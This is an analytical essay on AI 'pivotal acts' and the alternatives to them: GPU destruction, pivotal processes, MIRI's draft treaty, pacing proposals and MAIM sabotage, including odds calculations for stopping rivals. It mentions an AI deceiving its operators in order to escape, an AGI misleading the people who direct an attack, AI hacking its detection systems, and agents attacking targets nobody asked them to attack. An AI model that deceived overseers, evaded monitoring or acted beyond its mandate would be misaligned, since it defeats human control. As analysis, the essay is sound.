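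This is true of part of the comment. Police with search warrants threaten a private company but not the state that employs them. A government can also deal with rivals on its own territory without hacking them, by inspecting their warehouses, ordering them to hand over backups, and imprisoning people who refuse. It might miss something, as governments do when they search for drugs or illegal weapons, but it can keep looking for years.

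The technical obstacles hardly change when the rival is abroad. An intelligence agency has more people and money than a company, which helps it attack a variety of systems and get into isolated networks. But its software can't damage unplugged chips either, and it has no legal power to search a bank vault in another country. The hardest foreign rivals to reach are probably those that belong to other states, since states have the strongest reasons to isolate their systems and the means to retaliate. Bombing a foreign data centre would destroy the chips inside it, but it would be an act of war, and the attacking state would first have to know where all the data centres were.

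In the 2021 thread, one participant asked Yudkowsky whether the team in his example would have a major government behind it. Without one, the participant expected the nearest authorities to arrest the team as soon as it acted, seize its AGI and use it for something else. Yudkowsky agreed, saying he didn't see how a team would get into the necessary position in anything like the current world, even if it had solved alignment. The best possibility he could suggest was that Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, might suddenly make an emergency pact with Singapore. He did not expect the owners of any leading laboratory, or their governments, to knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act.

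The participant doubted that Singapore would be enough, because larger governments would be tempted to seize the AGI and the team, and Singapore would be under enormous legal and diplomatic pressure for having destroyed a great deal of other people's valuable property. Someone replied that governments would be much less inclined to threaten Singapore if its ally could find and melt any object it liked. That may well be true, but it again assumes overwhelming power, which would leave the team with little need for Singapore. Otherwise, Singapore's protection would be worth rather little. State backing therefore weakens the engineer's objection most when the state is a large country whose rivals are mainly at home, and Yudkowsky himself doesn't expect such a country to volunteer.

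### Whether every copy matters

Another answer to the engineer is that an attacker need not destroy everything a rival has. Building a dangerous AI requires chips, electricity, data, software and people who know how to use them, so reliably removing any one of these would be enough. Yudkowsky's example targets only the chips. Every rival would keep its weights, backups and engineers, but would have nothing to run the weights on.

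Offline backups matter much less if the attack targets the ability to build a dangerous AI. A backup of a model that is not yet dangerous could save its owner months of work and a great deal of money on retraining, but the owner would still need a large number of chips to build a dangerous one. Much the same is true of what the engineers remember.

Chips are also a sensible target because the most advanced ones come from a small number of very large factories, which are hard to hide. In a separate discussion of pivotal acts and government efforts to slow AI, one commenter wrote that "GPUs don't grow on trees" and saw no physical barrier to a halt lasting as long as people needed. The commenter thought the obstacles were political, the same ones facing any worldwide moratorium.

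But the engineer's points about hardware still apply to an attack on the ability to build AI. The actor would have to deal with the chips in use and in storage, as well as the CPUs and the disguised chips. It would not have to find all of them, because a rival with fifty GPUs can do far less than one with fifty thousand. This kind of attack should be judged by whether it keeps every adversary below the amount of computing power that a dangerous AI requires, not by whether it reaches "100% of adversaries." Nobody knows what the required amount is. Yudkowsky expects it to keep falling as algorithms improve, so leftover chips that are harmless this year may be dangerous in ten years.

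An attack on the rival's software would be less reliable. The engineer also quotes a suggestion to "subtly break their AI" with a cyberattack that stops a rival's system from doing anything and has no other effect. This would not require destroying hardware, and it might raise no alarm if the rival blamed its own mistakes. But a rival that noticed the attack could restore a clean copy from an offline backup and carry on with all of its chips intact, so the engineer's point about backups applies fully to this sort of attack.

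The claim that copies do not matter also depends on when the actor strikes, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it. If a rival has not yet trained a dangerous AI, taking away most of its chips may prevent it from ever doing so. Once the rival has trained one, a single backup and a modest number of surviving GPUs could be enough to restart it, so the actor would have to find every copy or every usable group of chips.

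## The objection to one actor doing it, and the proposals to share the task

Critch's own objection to pivotal acts would apply even if an attack could reach every rival. His first post is mostly about the years before the attack, when a company has to hire people, work with other companies and deal with governments while planning to shut down its competitors by force. He thinks the plan would do harm in those years whether or not the company carried it out.

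### What the intention would do to the team

Such a company would need employees who accept, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. Critch expects them to distrust neighbouring institutions, which would then stop cooperating with them. The distrust would also spread inside the company. A small group can maintain a feeling of "us against the world", but as it grows, people leave for other companies and newcomers arrive with more ordinary opinions. Colleagues may suspect these newcomers of wanting to back out of the plan. If the team obtained a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defence, and they might act rashly.

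Other companies would hear of the plan from the company's former employees. They would fear for their property and their safety, since an attack on their hardware might go wrong and injure someone. Critch expects frightened competitors to race harder and take more risks. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that the company's chief executive would also have reason to worry, because developers willing to attack other firms for the greater good might walk out with a thumb drive and use the AI against their own employer.

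These are predictions, and Critch gives no example of a company that tried it. He had met at least a dozen people who sincerely wanted AGI developers to shut each other down, but he said none of the leading laboratories agreed with them. One commenter doubted that the intention would affect the race much, because companies already have so many other reasons to race.

Another commenter proposed a compromise in which nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a decent person who happens to be able to do one should do it. The commenter didn't think this norm would speed up the race, since well-meaning teams would be just as happy for another well-meaning team to get there first. This reasoning assumes that each team trusts the others' motives and competence, and Critch objects that planning for pivotal acts destroys this trust.

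Intending to carry out a pivotal act could also make a team easier to deceive. A commenter pointed out that an AI trying to escape from a secure computer might well say that it had to be let out to stop all the bad AI companies. A team that had spent years preparing to stop those companies would be unusually ready to believe it.

### Whether the developer has to do the stopping

Critch also thinks that the usual argument for a pivotal act contains a fallacy. He accepts that somebody will probably build a deadly AGI if the world lets every project continue, but he doesn't think it follows that the first group to build a safe one should destroy everyone else's hardware, because somebody else could stop the other projects. A company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has AGI, and it could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those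 people could then help bring in regulation.

He thinks humanity should have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI loose on the internet, and suggests devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that ruins electronics. But he thinks AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build them, partly because an AGI directing such an attack might be deceiving its operators.

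Yudkowsky replied that this sounded obviously impossible in real life. He told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, which he said should be vastly simpler. Critch answered that he might bet the same way as Yudkowsky if he were watching from outside the universe, but he saw no use in giving up on mainstream institutions.

The example of gain-of-function research came from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. He wrote that governments had seen plenty of proposals for a ban and plenty of frightening demonstrations, and still hadn't banned it. He admitted the analogy was imperfect, but thought AI was the harder case, partly because there is no giant economic incentive to make viruses deadlier. One commenter argued in Critch's favour that a dangerous virus mainly threatens individuals, whereas an AI that could plainly overthrow a government threatens the state itself,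 and states look after their own survival.

Wentworth's more important complaint was that Critch never made the comparison his conclusion needs. Critch lists the costs of planning to act alone but doesn't argue that they are as bad as the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. Wentworth believed that aiming to act alone made success more likely "by multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for how other people would react. Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the intentions that must come before it.

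Wentworth is right that the comparison matters and that Critch does not supply it. But he gives no support for his own figure, which is a very strong claim. Two orders of magnitude is a factor of a hundred, so even if a lone team were certain to succeed, governments acting together would have at most a 1% chance. If the lone team had a 10% chance, the governments would have at most 0.1%. The figure also does not account for the effects of a failed attempt by a lone team, which could leave its rivals more frightened and better defended.

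The two sides also disagree about what a pivotal act should be compared to. A critic compared it to releasing a harmless virus that makes people favour a ban on gain-of-function research. Wentworth preferred the comparison to a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. He would release that one without waiting for official approval, which would take at least ten years while people kept dying of viruses. He suspects that most people object to pivotal acts because such acts sound like something a villain would do. However, the critic's comparison is closer in one respect, because immunity to disease takes nothing from anybody, whereas the usual pivotal act destroys people's property and prevents them from doing something they want to do.

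A year later, Wentworth wrote that he should probably lose some credit as a forecaster, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI work. There was still no ban, and he did not expect one.

One of Critch's readers described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned, godlike AI in a basement would need no political ability, and someone who already ruled the world would need no technical ability. Any realistic plan needs some of each, and a team with less of one needs more of the other. On this view, Wentworth and Critch disagree about which ability people are more likely to have enough of.

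### The day after

Another commenter said they had never understood what a team was supposed to do after melting the world's GPUs. They argued that every government would regard the team as an enemy and destroy it unless it could defend itself. Countries would then rebuild their chip factories and carry on, with more hostility than before. The team's AI would therefore have to be able to defeat every army in the world. The team would probably also have to become the government, take over the existing ones, or win them over to keep society from collapsing.

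An AI that could do all this safely would need far more than an exceptional ability to design tiny machines. The commenter doubted that it would be much easier to build than one fully aligned with human values. If the commenter is right, a team that chose a narrow task would still have to solve the whole alignment problem.

Another commenter thought the act might justify itself, because people would be angry at first but also amazed, and would have conclusive proof that AI research is dangerous. The commenter still doubted that a small laboratory could manage it without starting a nuclear war or accidentally destroying the world. And a government that had just watched a company melt its chips might conclude that it urgently needed a similar weapon.

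An AI that obeyed every order could still cause trouble. One critic expected people to fight over who gave the orders, with the most ruthless likely to win. Handing the AI to a government or an international body would not help, the critic thought, because officials would keep thinking of other uses for it, and sooner or later one of them would order something catastrophic. This objection applies to sharing such an AI as much as to owning one, but it has much less force against an agreement that nobody will build one.

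In a separate discussion, a critic objected that the idea of a pivotal act "tries to turn a political problem into a technological one". The critic argued that a rule against building AGI restricts people's freedom, and that either most people agree to the rule and enforce it on the rest, or a minority imposes it with overwhelming power. The critic considered "pivotal act" a euphemism for the minority's method. The critic thought that people would never accept having such a weapon pointed at them, however good the intentions of whoever held it, and that if the whole world did agree to its use, it would be regulation with an unusual means of enforcement.

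A defender replied that regulation strong enough to prevent people from training AI across many home computers would be quite authoritarian too. The critic agreed that all the options were bad, but that doesn't make them equally bad. Voters can repeal a harsh law or replace the people who enforce it, but they would have no such power over a team that had just disabled every army's computers.

### The pivotal process

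In his second post, Critch tries to keep the result of a pivotal act without relying on a single actor. His example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed some of it in their own territories.

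He agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, but draws the opposite lesson. If one actor can change the world's course only by doing something very dangerous, he argues, people shouldn't encourage any one actor to try. He thinks a process is safer because the world changes piece by piece, and easier because nobody has to hide a drastic plan or recruit people willing to carry it out. He admits that the coordination would be very difficult and does not predict that humanity will manage it. He also asks readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that the immune system would be enough.

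Yudkowsky replied that this was the same coercion described vaguely. He asked Critch to describe the global dictatorship that would run the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would inflict on countries that refused. He asked whether the plan included drones to kill political leaders who opposed it, and who would control the drones. He had said "burn all GPUs", he wrote, "to be frank about these things being scary". He added that nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less scary until Critch made it more specific.

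Other readers raised practical problems. One believed that a non-nuclear pulse weapon still needs an explosive charge, so a network able to hit any computer would amount to a network of missiles. A false alarm would launch one, possibly from the United States into China or Russia. Another thought that software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be large and complicated, so a capable AI could hack it. The AI could suppress the alarm or move to computers that were shielded or out of range, so a shared system could leave gaps, as an attack could.

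Yudkowsky is right that Critch's example depends on force and that Critch does not say what happens to a country that refuses to take part, which is the hard case. But Yudkowsky assumes a single world authority, which Critch wants to avoid. If several governments each enforced a law at home, they would still be using force, but each would answer to its own courts and public, at least where these have any power.

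### Christiano's objection to single acts

Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, goes further than Critch and denies that anyone needs a decisive act. Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, thinks aligned AIs can shorten the dangerous period in several ordinary ways. They can speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly what unaligned AI could do, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively, presumably things like unguarded computers and easy ways to make money. Each of these lowers the risk somewhat, and none has to eliminate it alone. He thinks that looking for a single pivotal act gives people an unrealistic picture of what AI companies should do.

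Christiano also objects that many of Yudkowsky's examples require a laboratory to gain overwhelming military superiority and then use it only for a limited purpose, such as restricting powerful computers. The same superiority would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He believes Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world in secret, how strongly governments would respond, and "how toxic this kind of plan is".

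Christiano isn't especially hopeful about governments either. He says a policy of not building powerful AI would be difficult because it requires a kind of international cooperation that has often failed, even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was smaller. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge, and the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence. A policy success of this kind would be unusual in history, but he thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks humanity's survival is. Preferring the laboratory's route would require extreme confidence about how governments work, which he doesn't think Yudkowsky has earned.

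This is close to the comparison that Wentworth wanted from Critch, although Christiano states it mostly without argument. It also depends on his expectation that by the time any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AIs will already have killed people in more boring ways or transformed research and development. In the hopeful version, a careless rival's AI would appear in a world full of strong defenders, and nobody would have to find that rival's backups beforehand. If Yudkowsky is right that a single misaligned AI could kill everyone at once, lowering the risk a little at a time would not be enough.

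### MIRI's draft agreement

Yudkowsky had demanded a less vague proposal from Critch, and Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, eventually produced one. By then MIRI was calling for an immediate international halt to the development of more general and capable AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), by members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, sets out a draft treaty to bring about such a halt. The United States and China would sign first, because they lead the world in AI, and other countries would join later.

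The treaty relies mainly on monitoring hardware, since software is much harder to monitor. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Governments could therefore track new chips from the factory onward. They would also have to gather existing chips into facilities that inspectors can visit.

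The limits on training are measured in arithmetic operations. Developers would have to report any training run above 10^22 operations and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. They could not use more than 10^24 operations to train a model, or more than 10^23 to train an existing model further. By 2025, developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10^25 operations each, ten times the proposed limit, and the first of these was GPT-4.

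The proposal would allow a group of chips equivalent to sixteen or fewer H100s to stay outside the monitored facilities. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip made for AI, with three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory has about that many.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, in the number format developers commonly use for training. A cluster of sixteen running at 40% of that speed would take about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, but only eighteen days to reach 10^22, where the duty to report begins. Its owner could therefore probably hide a modest training run but not a very large one.

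The exemption would become more dangerous if people learned to train powerful models with less computing power, or to join many small clusters together over the internet. So the treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, better AI chips and training spread over many sites. This is the most intrusive part of the draft, because governments would have to control what scientists study and publish. MIRI cites the precedent of a 1946 American law that treated certain nuclear knowledge as secret from the moment anyone discovered it.

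The draft also answers Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse. Signatories could respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project with sanctions, visa bans, an appeal to the UN Security Council or, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military force. They would have to explain publicly why they used force, limit the harm to others, and stop once the project stopped. MIRI's proposal therefore still relies on coercion, but by states acting under rules instead of by a company with an AGI.

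An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve inspections unanimously, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers and committing both countries to check on each other with their own intelligence agencies. A country could also withdraw with a year's notice. During that year the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence, but it isn't clear how they would do this to a nuclear power that had stopped cooperating.

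In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues say they believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it, and that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI replies that many policies lack political will until they suddenly gain it, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. It suggests starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by secure channels between officials. In a separate post, Abecassis compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition and gives historical examples of enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. The comparison depends on both countries seeing AI itself as the threat, but each may be more afraid of the other.

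### The calls to slow down in 2026

In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter initially had 1,134 signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's article *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

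Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed this modest request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but noted that the signatories wanted to prepare for later coordination and were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described companies that increasingly saw a need to slow down but could not risk doing so alone. Yudkowsky starts from much the same problem, but the signatories wanted governments to solve it, as Critch had suggested.

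The US government had already shown that it could hold back individual companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its own. But such measures give the government no control over foreign rivals.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted each leading company to give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and promised that Anthropic would do so whatever others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety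 standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei did not want a halt. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he wrote that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. Yudkowsky had suggested that the work might take thirty years or more. If Amodei is right, a fairly short slowdown among the leaders would be useful even if other companies kept going, but if Yudkowsky is right, those companies would have plenty of time to catch up.

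Amodei also insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he supported restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and stronger protection against the theft of models. These measures might give the leaders room to slow down, but they also make it easy for China to see the plan as a way to keep it behind.

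The heads of rival companies responded favorably. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan. Governments were much less receptive. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance.

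Yet the US government did take smaller steps. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which resembles the early stages of MIRI's path. The White House also reached a voluntary accord with leading AI companies that, in Amodei's account, recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators. Critch had predicted in 2022 that surprising AI abilities would persuade influential outsiders to support regulation. So far the results are some temporary restrictions, the hotline and the accord, which are more than Wentworth first expected but still far from enough to stop anyone.

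In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and provide for pacing more generally. He still considered a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believed that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

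Amodei hopes that a careful company at the front will lead others to copy its safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz is not persuaded that this strategy is safe enough. He objects that the company's presence at the front also leads others to race toward superintelligence, and that even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law that brought every company up to Anthropic's standard could still leave several of them able to cause the disaster that a pivotal act is meant to prevent.

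## How complete the stop must be, and whether repeated sabotage could be enough

An attacker may be very likely to reach any given rival and still be unlikely to reach them all. The size of this difference depends mostly on how many rivals there are and how much they have in common.

### The chance of hitting every target

Suppose an attacker has n targets and hits each one independently with probability p. The chance of hitting all of them is p^n. With a 99% chance against each target, the attacker has about a 90% chance of hitting all of 10 targets, but only about a 37% chance of hitting all of 100. To have a 90% chance of hitting all 100, the attacker needs about a 99.9% chance against each.

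| Chance of hitting each target | All of 10 | All of 100 | All of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | practically nil |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An attacker with 100 targets and a 99% chance of success against each will miss one on average. That would be a very good result in most wars, but if a single surviving target can end the world, the attack fails nearly two times in three.

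Large data centres run much the same software on much the same chips, so one flaw might let an attacker into all of them. If there is a 99% chance that the flaw works, and it works either everywhere or nowhere, the attacker has a 99% chance of hitting all 100 targets, compared with 37% if each attack independently had a 99% chance of success.

Even if targets share a flaw, the chance of hitting all of them can't be higher than the chance of hitting the hardest one. Suppose 99 ordinary data centres each have a 99.9% chance of being hit, and one isolated military laboratory has a 50% chance. If these chances are independent, the attacker has about a 45% chance of hitting all 100, and perfecting the attack on the data centres would raise it only to 50%. An isolated rival is harder to reach and also less likely to have the flaw that the others share.

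The targets can also affect each other in ways that help the defenders, since the first victim may warn the rest. If the attacker has a 99% chance of hitting each of 10 targets, this can't hurt the attacker much, because even if no two attempts ever fail together, the attacker hits every target 90% of the time. With 100 targets at 99% each, if no two attempts ever fail together, exactly one target survives every time.

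Repeating the attack makes a complete stop much more likely. An attacker who hits 90% of the remaining targets in each round would leave, on average, 10 of 100 targets after the first round, 1 after the second, and 0.1 after the third. Three such rounds are as effective as a single round that hits 99.9%. But this assumes that the survivors are as easy to hit as the others were, when many of them survived because they had better defences, and after the first round they know that somebody is attacking.

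### How many targets there are

The number of developers near the frontier depends on how far behind a developer can be and still count. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led with closed models, while many of the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai. The number of developers within half a year of the leaders is probably closer to ten than to a hundred, but more are within two years.

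Stopping even a few companies may require attacking many places, though, because one developer may use many buildings. Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the research institute RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China would each have to hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's homeland.

The chips are spread very unevenly. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja, who want states to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, point out that leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, kept in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Universities, small companies and gamers in practically every country also own GPUs. An attacker could remove most of the world's AI computing power by destroying a fairly small number of buildings, but could never destroy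 every chip that way.

Published weights are even harder to remove. A developer can take a model's file off its website, but other people will still have the copies they downloaded. A court can order people to delete the file, but it can't check the drives of people it doesn't know about. Published methods are also hard to remove, because researchers have read them, taught them to students and built them into their own software.

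It therefore makes little sense to treat each copy as a target and work out the odds. Anyone who wants to stop a dangerous open-weight model has to either act before its developer publishes it or deprive people of the hardware to run it.

### What one survivor costs

If the remaining projects are not yet dangerous, an incomplete attack still gains some time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

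Suppose an attack stopped all the closed developers but missed the developers of open-weight models. If the open-weight developers continued at the same speed, they would match the old frontier in about four months and reach every later level about four months after the closed developers would have.

The delay depends heavily on whether the survivors speed up or slow down. Suppose the closed developers were a year away from a dangerous AI and the survivors were four months behind them, with 16 months of work left at their usual speed. If losing the leaders halved the survivors' speed, they would take 32 months, and the attack would delay dangerous AI by 20 months instead of four. If they became a third faster, they would take only 12 months, and there would be no delay.

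If sabotage stopped the leading AI projects, the projects behind them might also slow down, because they learn from the leaders. They can read the leaders' papers, train their own models on outputs from the leaders' models, and avoid approaches that the leaders have tried and dropped. Without anyone ahead of them, they would have to make more of the mistakes themselves. The sabotage might also damage chip factories or cloud companies that the remaining projects depend on.

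On the other hand, they could hire the engineers whose employers had just lost everything, and their government might give them money and chips because it feared another attack. They might also have better models than the ones they had published. Someone might already have stolen the leaders' weights. Harris and Harris (2025) report in *America's Superintelligence Project* that insiders told them foreign states regularly stole weights from leading American laboratories. If that is true, any thief that survived the attack could start at the old frontier straight away.

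The estimate of four months is uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model 3.4 months older. But the gap seems larger for some abilities. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyber tasks in October 2026, and at about seven months on a test of questions about assembling IKEA furniture.

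Developers can also tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applied to Epoch's figure, the true lag would be nearly eight months. The analysis also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that run open models for them may run them badly.

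These figures also measure how long ago the closed models were as good as the open ones are now, not how long the open ones will take to catch up. When yaroslavvb made the comparison in June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If the closed models had recently made an unusually large jump, the open ones might take much longer than 3.4 months to gain those nine points.

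So the delay could plausibly range from almost nothing to a couple of years. A couple of years would give Amodei the extra year or two he hopes for, but it is far short of the indefinite suspension Yudkowsky wants.

### Whether a complete stop would buy time

Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that stopping every rival removes one reason to hurry, but the people who did it may have others. He worries that someone will build an AI that does exactly what its designers specified, and that the specification will turn out to be terrible.

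He deliberately makes the scenario favourable to the pivotal act. A group of people enhance their own intelligence, then build a limited AI that uploads them and gives them unlimited time to work. Competing projects can no longer threaten them. The AI keeps everyone sane and calm, and guarantees that any AI they build later will pursue precisely the goal they choose. A majority can vote to launch a "Sovereign AI", which will reorganise the world according to that goal. A majority can also take away other members' votes.

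They have improved the enhancement method several times, each time testing the new version on only a quarter of the group in case it had side effects. After the upload, the most recently enhanced members realise that the latest version has changed their values. The others could discover this at any time and take away these members' votes, so their only chance of influencing the Sovereign AI is to get the group to launch it soon.

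A popular proposal for the Sovereign AI already exists, and nobody has found a serious problem with it. The original plan was to study it for a very long time. But the members whose values changed are also the cleverest in the group, and probably the most persuasive. They can argue that waiting is dangerous because the next enhancement might produce someone brilliant with alien values who hides the change. They would be right, since this has just happened with them.

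Cederborg argues that people clever enough to build such an AI could still miss a flaw in its goal, because the two tasks take different skills, just as knowing how to put a man on the moon is different from knowing what a moon programme will do to society. His example is a real proposal called Parliamentarian CEV, in which an AI would act on a compromise among everyone's idealised wishes. Nobody noticed for years that the compromise gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake.

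The same hurry can arise without secret changes or enhanced people. In a second example, the public controls the limited AI and needs a two-thirds vote to launch the final one. The current majority has enough votes, but a minority with different values grows every year. The majority may decide to launch now, with a goal it hasn't properly examined, before it loses the votes to do so.

A reader objected that an act isn't pivotal unless it buys ample time. Another pointed out that Arbital counts its upload example as pivotal even though the researchers may still fail. Cederborg's original title used the term "pivotal act", but he changed it.

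He offers the scenario as a counterexample to the belief that people can safely leave this work until later. A single plausible case is enough for that, but it doesn't show how likely such a rush is. The designers could also prevent some versions of it, for instance by building the limited AI to refuse any launch for the first fifty years. But they would have to think of this and agree on it beforehand, probably while racing their rivals to build the limited AI. A complete stop is therefore worth most to a group that has already settled how it will share power afterwards.

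### Mutual assured AI malfunction

People who want only to delay a dangerous project can accept much less than a complete stop. The best-known plan of this kind comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain overwhelming power through AI. Other states have a reason to interfere because the rival could dominate them if it controls its superintelligence and would endanger everyone if it loses control.

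*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that something like MAIM is already the default, because leading AI projects are easy to damage, and that it should be made more orderly.

A state taking part in MAIM would only have to damage the AI projects aimed at dominance, not shut down every project in the world, and it could attack again when they recovered. Several states would hold this power over each other, so none would have to become the world's only AI developer. In the best case, nobody attacks, because governments expect any dangerous project to be sabotaged and don't start one.

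The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps. States would begin with spying and covert interference, such as tampering that spoils a training run. They could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The early steps give a rival the chance to back down and let the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough.

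Small groups and terrorists can't easily be deterred in this way. A separate part of the strategy aims to keep advanced chips and other dangerous capabilities out of their hands. MAIM therefore relies on dangerous AI needing a project large enough for a state to find. If a few hundred ordinary GPUs were ever enough to build it, states would face the long list of targets they had hoped to avoid.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe the aim as holding off destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to a system with better verification. Repeated sabotage could do this without ever destroying a project. For example, if a project needs two years of undisturbed work, and an attack every six months wipes out three months of progress, it takes nearly four years.

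However, the attacker has to keep succeeding. If a state has a 90% chance each year of keeping a rival from finishing, it has about a 73% chance of doing so for three years in a row, but only about 35% for ten. The chances multiply across years just as they do across targets, so repeated sabotage seems much better suited to gaining a few years than to keeping superintelligence from ever being built.

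MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives a small amount of evidence from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments in an imagined crisis. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both. In the exercises that MIRI's writer had seen, no amount of spying, hacking or bombing halted AI development. Such games reflect the assumptions of their designers and players, but the result is roughly what one would expect if each attack delayed a project by a few months.

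### Whether states would see the danger in time

A state can sabotage a dangerous project only if it knows the project is dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest watching for an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next.

MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. If the recursion took only days or weeks, the attackers might not have time to respond. It might also have no clear start, because developers can automate their research a little at a time. Amodei described this sort of gradual change in 2026 when he said AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance, when even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do and often make it more capable after training it.

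Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to allow inspections. MIRI replies that this is circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, and it needs inspections to detect a dangerous AI project. Without inspections, the state might have to threaten things that are not clearly part of such a project, which looks a lot like blackmail.

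A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), also argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal allows for. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. He and two colleagues at RAND had earlier warned that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

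Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival seems eager to test the limit. If a state misjudged what others would tolerate, it would learn of its mistake from the first mild act of sabotage.

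This is a good answer to the worry that a rival won't know where the line is, but the attacker also has to know when the rival has crossed it. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid is obvious to everyone, while automated research inside a private data centre may look much like the ordinary work the company did the month before.

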